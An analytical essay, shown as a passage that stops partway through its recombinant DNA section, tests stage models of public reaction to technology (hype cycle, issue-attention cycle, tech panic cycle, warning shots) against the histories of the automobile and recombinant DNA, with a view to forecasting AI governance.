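# Do public reactions to disruptive technologies follow predictable stages? The historical record and its use in forecasting AI governance

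## What the stage models claim and how they can be tested

According to stage models of technology, public reaction to new technologies passes through the same phases in the same order. The phases vary by author, but most versions begin with excitement or indifference, move through alarm, and end in some kind of adjustment, when people stop arguing about the technology and use it. Economists, business analysts and psychologists have proposed such sequences since the early 1970s. At least one has entered ordinary speech, and people who have never read a report by the consulting firm Gartner will say that a product has fallen into "the trough".

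If reactions to new technologies come in a fixed order, a forecaster could find AI's place in the sequence and predict what comes next, such as whether the present alarm will fade by itself or whether legislators will wait for a disaster before they act. People already use the models this way, but they draw opposite advice from them. Writers who think that fear of new technology runs in a cycle tell governments to hold off until the fear has passed, while those who think that rules follow disasters tell governments to prepare before one comes. At most one of these views can be right about AI, and quite possibly neither is.

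### Five sequences

The best known model is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time with five phases. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn drew it in 1995, and the firm now publishes hype cycles for many fields every year. As Gartner describes the phases, the innovation trigger is a possible breakthrough that attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists. At the peak of inflated expectations there are some success stories and many failures. Interest falls in the trough of disillusionment, when trials disappoint and some suppliers go out of business. On the slope of enlightenment, firms work out what the technology is good for and buy second- and third-generation products. Mainstream adoption takes off on the plateau of productivity. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, place the rise and fall of expectations mainly before the start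 of the S-shaped adoption curves of older models. The hype cycle concerns buyers and investors and has no phase for harm, protest or law, so it bears on governance only indirectly, for instance if legislators lose interest in a technology when the market does.

The economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes how public attention to American domestic problems rises and falls, including problems that no technology caused. His issue-attention cycle starts with a pre-problem stage, when a bad condition worries some experts but the public has not noticed it. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who also become euphorically confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. Next people realise that a solution would cost money and end arrangements that benefit millions. One of Downs's examples was the car, since drivers cause smog and congestion but do not want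 to stop driving. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or feel threatened by the remedy, and by then another issue is drawing attention. In the post-problem stage the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, though most of the agencies and programmes created during the surge survive.

Downs expected this cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population by his reckoning. The problems also had to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to have no lasting power to excite. Readers tend to group his cycle with Gartner's, and *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reproduces much of his article, calls the two "not dissimilar". Their shapes are alike, but Gartner's curve ends in success, while Downs's cycle ends with the problem still there.

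The tech panic cycle describes how fear of a technology rises and falls. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn introduced its first version, the "privacy panic cycle", in a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank (ITIF, 2015). It has four stages. During "trusting beginnings", few people have the technology and few worry about it. Privacy campaigners then raise the alarm at the "point of panic", which starts the "rising panic" stage. Journalists and policymakers join in, and fear peaks at the "height of hysteria". During "deflating fears", consumers use the technology and see its benefits, and in the "moving on" stage most of them no longer fear it. On its summary page, ITIF describes the cycle as a more pernicious corollary to the hype cycle.

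The historical cases in 2015 were photography, the transistor and RFID tags, the small radio chips that shops and warehouses attach to goods. For RFID, *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015), the slides for the launch event, also charts the number of articles on privacy in each two-year period from 2000 to 2015. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) extends the model beyond privacy, adds cases on printed books, recorded sound and film, and puts generative AI in the rising-panic stage. It attributes the rise in panic mostly to incentives: campaigners need funding, established industries feel threatened, and journalists want readers.

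The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, looked at worries about children and media, and at her own discipline's part in them. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben sets this beside current claims about smartphones and finds the questions nearly identical. Her cycle also has four stages:

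1. Panic creation. A new medium takes up more and more of children's time, and adults connect it with whatever social trend already troubles them.
2. Political outsourcing. Politicians gain by taking a stand against the medium, then hand the search for answers to scientists.
3. Wheel reinvention. Researchers have no theory left over from the last medium, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole.
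4. No progress; new panic. Good evidence comes too late to guide policy, another technology arrives, and the boulder rolls back down the hill.

People who work on AI risk describe a fifth sequence, centered on the "warning shot". This is a harmful event, smaller than the worst a technology could cause, that draws attention to its danger. Political scientists call it a "focusing event". In this sequence, a technology enters public use, and people dismiss the early warnings because nothing bad has happened yet and the technology makes money. One or more harmful events then change opinion, institutions adapt, and the system settles into a new equilibrium with some monitoring. Thalidomide is a standard illustration. Around 10,000 children had severe birth defects after their mothers took the drug in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and governments then rebuilt their systems for testing medicines.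 The response is not always a good one. After the Titanic sank, new rules required ships to carry more lifeboats, and the extra weight helped make the Eastland so top-heavy that it capsized in Chicago in 1915, killing 844 people.

In this sequence, the regulatory lag is the time from a technology's first public use to the first binding national rule aimed at its main hazard.

### Why concern ends

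These models have much the same shape, in which public reaction rises and then subsides. They differ in how they explain the decline.

Grady and Castro argue that fear fades because people try the technology and find that the alarmists exaggerated. In the warning-shot sequence, people dismiss a correct early fear until harm confirms it, and then law ends the episode. Orben accepts neither account. In her cases, from radio to social media, evidence never calmed the public, and people moved the worry to the next medium. In Downs's model, the public gives up because the solution would cost too much, which can happen even when the danger is real.

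The choice among these models has practical consequences, most clearly where two that cover nearly the same history lead to conflicting advice. Grady and Castro ask policymakers to pause any new rules aimed at generative AI until the hysteria dissipates. Orben thinks waiting is a mistake. She draws on David Collingridge's argument, in his 1980 book on the social control of technology, that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are apparent, so much else depends on it that control has become slow and expensive. She wants governments to act early on incomplete evidence, then monitor the results and adjust. She also expects a seriously harmful technology to appear eventually, even if none of the media in her history was one.

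Grady and Castro acknowledge that there may have been a real risk even when a fear never came true, since society and markets often adapted to reduce it. I think this is a large concession, because their advice depends on fears fading without much help. In their own cases, governments censored films, and American musicians struck until record companies agreed to pay royalties. If measures like these helped prevent the feared outcomes, then the fading of fear is a poor argument against regulation.

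Their film case also shows that the choice of danger affects which stage model fits. They treat film as a scare about the corruption of the young, which fits the panic cycle. But early film was also a fire hazard. In 1897 a fire that started at a film projector killed more than 120 people at a charity bazaar in Paris, and Britain's first cinema statute, in 1909, was a fire-safety law. Treating fire as the main hazard gives something close to the warning-shot sequence, with Britain legislating thirteen years after its first public screenings in 1896.

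### What a test needs

A stage model can fit almost any history unless its user specifies beforehand an indicator to measure, an order, a duration, an ending, and a result that would refute the model. All five models leave some of these unspecified.

Gartner's 2003 guide for clients labelled the vertical axis of the hype cycle "visibility", and Gartner now labels it "expectations". In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, Gartner's Mark Raskino explained that visibility is only a symptom, and that the axis really represents people's belief in the future value of an innovation. That belief is much harder to observe. Shi and Herniman call the variable equivocal, and list patents, media coverage and media searches among the proxies that researchers have tried. These need not peak in the same year. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*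 (2025) argues that few studies have checked the model against real-time data, and that proxies such as web traffic miss what users felt at the time.

One way to test the hype cycle is to use Gartner's placements of technologies on the curve as data. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, combined hype cycles from successive years. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for the predicted pattern and found inconsistencies.

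The RFID count has a different weakness. The number of articles would fall under any of the rival explanations, so the decline cannot help anyone choose between them. Castro would expect it if the fears were unfounded, Downs if readers got bored, and Orben if reporters had moved on to smartphones. Coverage would also fall if companies had quietly changed how they used the tags.

The models allow exceptions to their claims about order, which makes those claims harder to refute. Downs wrote that his stages "almost always" occur in sequence. Grady and Castro allow for "micropanics" after the main panic has passed, so a fresh rise in fear need not count against their model. *Sora is Incredible and Scary* (2024), a study of OpenAI's video generator, suggests that text-to-video AI may have its own hype cycle, be one innovation within the larger cycle of generative AI, or show several peaks and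 not conform to a hype cycle at all. That is a fair summary of the possibilities, but it gives forecasters no definite prediction.

Stated durations are even rarer. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) says the passage often takes three to five years. The Sora researchers quote an older rule of five to eight years for normal technologies and two to four for fast ones. Together, these estimates range from two to eight years. Downs lets the length of each stage vary with the issue. Grady and Castro call the path of fear "predictable", but their cases run at very different speeds. They put the point of panic over books in the early nineteenth century, some three and a half centuries after Gutenberg's press, and the point of panic over recorded sound about thirty years after Edison's phonograph. A legislator could not use a cycle that fits both to predict when a stage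 will arrive.

The end of Gartner's curve is also hard to test. Gartner says some innovations "fall off along the way", so a technology that disappears in the trough doesn't count against the curve. The tech panic cycle has a worse version of this problem. *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015), by a commentator who had spoken at the report's launch and praised it, objects that Castro and McQuinn never specify what harm would be serious enough to justify alarm. Without that threshold, no observation could distinguish a false alarm from a justified one.

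The choice of cases makes matters worse. Grady and Castro's list includes books, records and films but not asbestos or leaded petrol, whereas the warning-shot literature tends to use cases such as thalidomide, poison gas and the ozone hole. Both lists suffer from a selection effect, because cases were included on the basis of how they turned out.

Downs's model is the one stage model that has been turned into a set of explicit propositions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood 1985) begins by pointing out two ambiguities in it. Downs wrote in one place that the cycle governs most key domestic problems and in another that not all major problems go through it. He also left unclear whether the public realises the cost before or after the government acts. The order matters because an agency that already exists does not dissolve when voters lose interest.

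Peters and Hogwood used government activity as their indicator because a new organisation has a legal basis, a budget and staff. They counted every change in the structure of the US federal government from March 1933 to July 1982, a total of 2,071 events, and classified each as a creation, replacement or abolition. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The 1970s held 67 per cent of the events in environmental policy, but the busiest decade in natural resources held only 29 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent that an even spread over five decades would give. Activity peaked during the peak of public concern or just after it. It then stayed above its old level, as Downs's remark about surviving institutions implies. In the areas with data on both sides of a peak, Peters and Hogwood put activity 66 per cent higher afterwards.

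Peters and Hogwood's last result is weaker than it looks. By their own counts, transportation, one of the areas they cite for it, had 59 events in the nearly 27 years before its 1960s peak (about 2.2 a year) and 22 in the twelve and a half years after (about 1.8 a year). The environment figures begin in the 1960s and stop in 1982, so they cannot show whether the 1970s were a peak or the start of a plateau. Other researchers can find these faults only because Peters and Hogwood fixed their indicator and published their counts.

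### The scoring sheet

Six dates are enough to compare a technology's history with all five models. A historian can identify these dates for the automobile, recombinant DNA, nuclear power, the internet and generative AI.

| Date | What counts |
|---|---|
| First public use | The year people outside the developer's organisation could first buy the technology, use it or live beside it |
| First organised warning | The year a group, as opposed to a lone critic, publicly named the main hazard |
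| Peak of opposition or attention | The highest point of a named series, such as news articles, poll answers or protests |
| First binding rule | The first rule that any authority could enforce, local authorities included |
| First national statute on the main hazard | The year a national legislature passed a law aimed at that hazard |
| Settlement or reversal | The year after which the basic rules stopped changing much, or in which a government undid them |

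The regulatory lag runs from the date in the first row to the first binding national rule on the main hazard. That rule is usually the statute in the fifth row, but if a national agency issues one earlier, the agency's date counts. The scorer names the main hazard before looking up the dates because, as the example of film shows, choosing it afterwards would let the scorer make the lag long or short.

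Each case then gets a verdict on three points: whether the stages came in the predicted order, whether they came at a predictable pace, and whether the episode ended as the model requires. Only the hype cycle comes with figures for timing, so for the other models the test of pace is whether the intervals between stages are similar from case to case. The models differ most on how an episode should end, and the table lists what would count against each model.

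| Model | Required order | Required ending | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype cycle | Expectations peak and collapse before mainstream adoption | Wide and productive use | Adoption that climbs without a collapse, or a collapse without recovery |
| Issue-attention cycle | Expert concern, dramatic event, public alarm, decline | Problem largely unsolved, new agencies still in place | Attention that stays high for decades, or a decline that leaves no institutions behind |
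| Tech panic cycle | Fear peaks, then falls as use spreads | Fears prove exaggerated | Fear that grows with use, or a main hazard that proves real |
| Sisyphean cycle | Panic, call for research, research from scratch, new technology | Worry moves on unresolved | Evidence or law that settles the worry before a successor arrives |
| Warning-shot sequence | Warning, dismissal, harmful event, binding rule | A stable system of rules | A binding rule before any serious harm, or serious harm and no rule |

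Two of these models have a limited scope and should be judged within it. Orben wrote about children and leisure, so a poor fit with nuclear power is weak evidence against her account of television. Downs excluded problems that directly hurt most of the population, so his cycle doesn't cover a technology that does. Grady and Castro present the tech panic cycle as the general path of fears about new technologies, so it can be tested against fears of any new technology.

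Some of the dates are disputable, especially the peak of opposition, because few series of polls or article counts begin before the mid-twentieth century. Where historians disagree, the sheet records a range of years, and a verdict counts only if it holds at both ends of the range.

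## The automobile, 1890s to 1960s

Early cars frightened horses, covered walkers in dust and killed people. Death in a collision is the main hazard for scoring, but the horses and dust also matter because legislators wrote most of the first rules with them in mind. The United States has the fullest record, with official figures for road deaths and mileage in every year since 1900, but the harshest early restrictions came from other countries.

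### Speed limits and bans, 1865 to 1925

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, passed before the country had any cars, set strict rules for steam engines on roads, which were mostly heavy machines that hauled wagons. It required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk sixty yards ahead with a red flag and warn people with horses, according to the clause reprinted in Futility Closet's *Red Flag Laws* (2021). The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. According to *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied hard for the Act.

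Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead, now at twenty yards, according to *Locomotive Acts* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, dated 14 August, freed light vehicles from the old restrictions when it came into force on 14 November. Motorists drove from London to Brighton that day to mark the new Act. Many later accounts say they were celebrating the end of the red flag, an error that Motor Sport's *Red Flag* corrects. Britain's first binding rule came two decades before Carl Benz patented his car in 1886, and Parliament relaxed it almost as soon as there were light cars to drive.

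American states first regulated cars through registration and speed limits. In 1901, New York required owners to register their cars and Connecticut set a statewide speed limit. By 1906 the median state limit for cities was ten miles an hour, according to the historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007). Indiana's was eight, and had risen only to ten by 1919. These limits removed most of the advantage of owning a car, and the police could hardly enforce them.

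The government of the Swiss canton of Graubünden went further and banned cars from every road on 17 August 1900. It said that cars had endangered the mail coaches and other traffic, and that more such incidents could end in catastrophe, as quoted in the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920). Landwehr's *Graubünden* (2024) dates the ban a week later, but the court was citing the decision itself. Landwehr also describes resentment behind the ban, because villagers built and maintained many of the roads without pay and the first people to drive on them were rich visitors.

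Voters in the canton repeatedly blocked politicians' attempts to loosen the ban. In 1906 the cantonal parliament opened some roads to cars for a fee, and voters rejected this in October 1907. In 1910 it let cars use a single stretch of road from the border to the capital, Chur. Voters responded in March 1911 with a law that banned cars outright and barred the government from granting exceptions. When the First World War made horses scarce, the Swiss federal government used its emergency powers to let the canton license vehicles for carrying food and fuel, but only 22 received permits. In March 1920 voters rejected even a limited opening by 14,644 to 6,754.

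A group that included holders of the wartime permits sued the canton and lost. The judges held that a ban needed serious public reasons, such as danger to walkers, and that Graubünden had them. They also doubted whether the public's right to use a road included a right to drive a car on it.

The ban ended in steps. A government notice in the archive of Zwischengas, a Swiss classic-car publisher, shows that a vote in June 1923 opened some roads on trial and the ban returned when the trial law lapsed at the end of 1924. Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* reports nine refusals before the final vote, an account that omits the trial. On 21 June 1925, 52 per cent voted to lift the ban for good. Post buses had been running since 1919 and had cut nearly three hours from one route. The resorts had also begun to fear losing their guests. Within six years the canton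 had ten times as many vehicles.

Prince Edward Island, in Canada, banned cars in 1908. Offenders risked six months in jail or a $500 fine, according to a local history held by Island Archives (2023). The Lake Wakatip Mail (1911), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the legislature had unanimously refused to repeal the law. In 1913 the legislature allowed driving on Mondays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. The roads opened fully to cars in 1918 according to the local history, or in 1919 according to Library and Archives Canada, which credits a change in public opinion, though that explains little.

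The tech panic cycle partly explains how opinion changed in Graubünden. People used motor vehicles, found them helpful and changed their minds. But they did so because they decided that lorries and buses were worth the danger, not because they had found the danger to be imaginary.

### The fight over the street, 1920 to 1930

The American dispute was about deaths from the start. The annual figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) add up to about 61,000 road deaths in the 1910s and about 200,000 in the 1920s. Norton puts the 1920s total at probably well over 210,000. In cities, about three of every four victims were pedestrians, and the deaths of children caused the most anger. Safety campaigners put up posters of mothers holding limp children, and bereaved parents dedicated public monuments.

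Norton (2008) argues in *Fighting Traffic* that Americans had to change their idea of a street before they could rebuild cities for cars. In 1920 most city people saw the street as a public space where anyone could walk and children could play, so they blamed a driver who went faster than a horse for whatever happened. Courts mostly agreed. In 1923 a New York traffic judge said that driving was a privilege the state could withdraw (Norton, *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*). The Swiss judges had suggested something similar three years earlier.

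Critics of the car wanted different things. Parents wanted to know who was to blame. The police wanted order. Engineers who worked for downtown businesses wanted efficiency, and cars were inefficient because they took up so much room. For some years, motor clubs, dealers and manufacturers went along with these aims and paid for safety campaigns that blamed drivers.

Cincinnati changed its mind about limiting the speed of cars. In June 1922 a small committee began collecting signatures for an ordinance that would require every car in the city to carry a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Some 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the population. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, while supporters' entire budget of $1,392.66 came from one manufacturer. On 6 November 1923 the ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, according to Cincinnati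 Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, which is also the source of the other figures.

Norton treats the vote mainly as the shock that organised the industry, and he stresses the money behind the "no" campaign. The money mattered, but it cannot fully explain the result. Three times as many people had signed the petition as voted for the ordinance. The Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council opposed it along with the Chamber of Commerce, and opponents fairly pointed out that a driver could still coast downhill in neutral at any speed. Many residents seem to have wanted fewer deaths without wanting slower cars. This closely resembles Downs's third stage, when the public sees what it would have to give up for a remedy.

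Many police chiefs elsewhere also supported the idea. In a survey published in 1926, 318 favoured speed governors and 161 opposed them. To head off such rules, the car industry tried to shift the blame for accidents to pedestrians. In 1924 George Graham of the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, the manufacturers' association, set up a news service. Reporters filled in the association's forms after each accident, and it sent back statistics and its own conclusions about fault. Before the first forms came in, Graham had announced that most accidents would prove to be the pedestrian's fault. By November a New York magistrate, Bruce Cobb, was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents.

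The word "jaywalker" was the industry's most lasting weapon. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Norton found the insult in newspapers from 1909, though few people recognised it at first. Safety campaigns spread it. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit shouted it at careless walkers through a megaphone, and in Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed offenders cards that explained the term. Norton counted 119 articles that used it in five large newspapers in all the years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

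Making jaywalking an offence took longer. Norton told Hill (2025), in *Walk Don't Walk Actually Just Don't Walk*, that Minneapolis and Boston had rules for pedestrians by 1910 but barely enforced them, and that Kansas City enforced a "no jaywalking" law from 1912. Women in Kansas City hit policemen with their parasols, and people elsewhere ignored painted crossings. The method that worked came from Los Angeles, where an ordinance of January 1925 confined downtown walkers to crosswalks and made them obey signals. The young researcher Miller McClintock had drafted it for a commission that car interests dominated. The local automobile club broadcast many radio talks on the new rules. The police began by blowing whistles at offenders in front of a crowd, which worked better than fines and kept cases away from judges who might have sided with pedestrians. Other cities copied the code.

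According to Norton, most people accepted by 1930 that streets were chiefly for motor traffic. Other historians give the public a larger role in that change. Scott Bottles, writing about Los Angeles, concluded that people simply chose the car. Vehicle registrations support that view to some extent, since they rose from 9 million in 1920 to nearly 27 million in 1929. Norton replies that most city families still didn't own a car when the dispute ended. The two explanations are compatible, and the streets were still unsafe at that point. In Cincinnati, cars killed 103 people in the year of the vote, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934.

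The national figures, from the Federal Highway Administration, follow the same pattern for total deaths, though not for deaths per mile.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles | Registered vehicles (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.33 | 0.3 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 | 15.1 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.12 | 26.7 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 | 30.1 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 | 49.2 |
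| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 | 76.0 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 | 93.9 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 | 118.8 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 | 297.5 |

The early mileage figures are rough estimates. For 1923 the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* has 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 21.02.

### Why the federal law came in 1966

After 1930, Americans still worried about road deaths, but they looked for remedies in pedestrian control, school lessons, penalties for reckless drivers and better highways, and rarely in the design of the car. According to a Federal Highway Administration history, the industry supported safer roads and more skilled drivers for decades while building bigger and faster cars, because it believed safety did not sell. The federal government was unwilling to tell private companies what to make.

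The death rate per mile had fallen almost every year since the war, but between 1961 and 1966 it rose by about a tenth, and annual deaths rose by 40 per cent. On 22 March 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff, a former governor of Connecticut, opened hearings on what the federal government should do about traffic safety.

The hearings began eight months before the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which Lecker (2021) dates to 29 November 1965. Popular accounts nonetheless tend to start with the book, in which Nader accused manufacturers of selling cars they knew to be dangerous. Its great effect came later, largely because of General Motors. From early February 1966 the company had investigators spy on Nader and look into his private life. The resulting publicity helped make the book a bestseller, as *Auto safety crusader Ralph Nader testifies before Congress*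 recounts.

President Johnson asked Congress for a six-year, $700 million traffic safety act on 2 March 1966, and the administration's bills were introduced the same day. Ribicoff criticised them in the hearings that followed, according to the University of Delaware, and Congress toughened them. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) reports that Ribicoff's subcommittee had held 11 hearings and questioned 46 witnesses. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act passed the Senate 76 to 0 and the House 365 to 0, and Johnson signed it on 9 September. In his speech, he put the century's road deaths at more than 1.5 million, nearly three times American losses in all wars (LBJ Library, *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety*, 1966). The official series gives a similar figure, just under 1.49 million to the end of 1965.

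The Act let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. It is hard to tell from the totals alone how many lives it saved. Deaths per mile fell by 42 per cent in the fifteen years after 1966, but they had fallen by 47 per cent in the fifteen years before 1961, without any federal standards. The Act may have restarted a decline that had stalled. Better roads and medical care would also have lowered the death rate.

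### Order, timing and ending

| Date | The automobile in the United States |
|---|---|
| First public use | About 1896, when the first American makers began selling cars |
| First organised warning | 1913 at the latest, with the Syracuse safety campaign |
| Peak of opposition or attention | 1923 to 1925, and again in 1965 and 1966 |
| First binding rule | 1901 at the latest |
| First national statute on the main hazard | 1966 |
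| Settlement or reversal | About 1930, reopened in 1966 |

The regulatory lag is about seventy years. Part of it reflects the American constitution, which left traffic law to the states, and the states acted early. In 1932 Switzerland passed its federal law on motor traffic, 36 years after the first car went on display there. The peaks are the least certain entries, because no pollsters asked about cars in the 1920s and Norton's evidence comes from newspapers, court cases and trade journals.

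Between 1920 and 1930, events followed the order described by the tech panic cycle and the issue-attention cycle quite closely, with alarm giving way to second thoughts and then a loss of interest. Neither sequence holds over the whole period. Binding rules came a decade or so before organised alarm. The second wave of alarm came after almost everyone had got used to cars, when the country had 101 million licensed drivers, about half the population including children. Grady and Castro's "micropanics" and Downs's occasional revivals allow for small later waves, but this one produced the first federal law, which the first wave had failed to do. The hype cycle doesn't fit either, at least for adoption, because registrations rose every year from 1900 to 1930, until the Depression interrupted the rise.

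The warning-shot sequence only loosely matches the order of events. Road deaths came a few at a time in thousands of places, and no single crash changed the law. The closest thing to a focusing event was the scandal over General Motors' treatment of Nader, which involved no deaths. Orben's cycle does not apply because it concerns children's media.

The history of the automobile does not support the idea that public reactions move at a standard pace. Britain required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled road vehicles for 31 years. Graubünden banned cars for 25 years, while Prince Edward Island allowed some driving after five years and had lifted all restrictions after ten or eleven. American opposition faded about thirty years after the first sales and returned 35 years after that. The technology was much the same in each place, so the differences must come from local politics, roads and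 wars, which none of the models offers a way to predict.

**Ending.** The tech panic cycle fits the car badly because it requires fears to prove exaggerated. In the 1930s, after the argument had subsided, about 326,000 Americans died on the roads, 63 per cent more than in the 1920s. The annual death rate did not peak until 1937, at 30.8 per 100,000 people. The risk per mile fell by two-thirds between 1909 and 1930, but people drove so many more miles that the danger to the population as a whole still grew. Fear faded because people had come to accept the hazard and to hold pedestrians partly responsible for it.

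The last stage of Downs's cycle fits 1930 well, when the problem was unsolved but the safety councils, traffic engineers and school programmes were still in place. It does not fit 1966, when Congress returned to the problem and passed a stronger law. The warning-shot sequence correctly predicts the final state, a lasting system of safety standards, but that system came only after 1.5 million deaths. The hype cycle correctly predicts that the car would reach wide and productive use, though this was the easiest outcome to predict.

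## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to the present

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have spliced together from different organisms. They cut the DNA with a restriction enzyme, a protein that severs it at a particular sequence and can leave "sticky" ends. These ends let pieces cut by the same enzyme join easily, even if one came from a toad and the other from a bacterium. Researchers then put the hybrid into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*, which copies it each time it divides. The method made genes much easier to study and raised the prospect of using bacteria to make drugs such as insulin. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of them dangerous. Biologists feared that an engineered strain might carry antibiotic resistance, a toxin or a cancer-causing gene out of the laboratory. The main hazard to score is therefore an escaped microbe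 that causes disease. Worries about food need a separate score because they came later and in different places.

### The pause and Asilomar, 1971 to 1976

The first objections to recombinant DNA came from other biologists, whereas the first complaints about the car came from the people it endangered. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the workshop, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted others and then postponed the step that would have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson was himself involved in the affair, as he later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research.

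In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small scientific meetings in New England, that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the risks. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The letter, Singer and Soll (1973), asked only for a committee to study the problem, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* dates the call for a pause to this meeting.

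The Academy gave the job to Berg, whose group called for a pause. Eleven scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, signed *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which appeared in *Science* that July. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they lacked, and linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any data existed. They also asked NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting. Every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

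The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the final list of about 150 scientists, roughly 90 of them American. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, another organiser, told the audience on the first morning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

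The participants disagreed for two days. A working group proposed elaborate restrictions on plasmid research, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson embarrassed its members by asking which of them had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end it. Sydney Brenner helped the meeting towards a decision by promoting "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which offered a way to resume work. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers also helped by describing the lawsuits that an accident could bring and suggesting that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's formula: "Work should proceed, but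 with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the full statement.

In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed that containment should match the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and said a few should not be done, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

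NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976, with stricter conditions than Asilomar had recommended. They assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological containment level. P1, the lowest physical level, required only ordinary good laboratory practice. P3 required negative air pressure, so that air flowed into the laboratory, and P4 required airlocks and a shower on the way out. At the biological level EK2, researchers had to use a weakened *E. coli* of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound only those who took NIH money, but Johnson (1982) told Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies soon imposed them on their own grant holders and that most companies followed them voluntarily.

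### Cambridge and Congress, 1976 to 1978

Most of the public alarm came after the scientists thought they had dealt with the problem. Time's *Doomsday*, a 1977 cover story, blamed newspapers, saying they had paid little attention until Asilomar and then run scare headlines, but Fredrickson remembered the first reports from the meeting as respectful. The largest fight started over Harvard's plan to put a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held a hearing on it the day NIH released the guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recalls high-school students singing "This Land Is Your Land" and an official dressed as the American flag. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein".

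On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and later extended it. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of residents that included a nurse, a physician and a former councillor. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the board met twice a week through the autumn, questioned Harvard and MIT scientists and staged debates between rival proposals.

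The board recommended that the research go ahead. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and made the board's recommendations law, with rules that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's. The city wanted laboratory technicians on the committees that reviewed experiments, and safety training for staff. The ordinance also covered all researchers in the city, whoever funded their work. Residents with no stake in the research had spent months on the details and reached conclusions close to the experts', which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public panicked.

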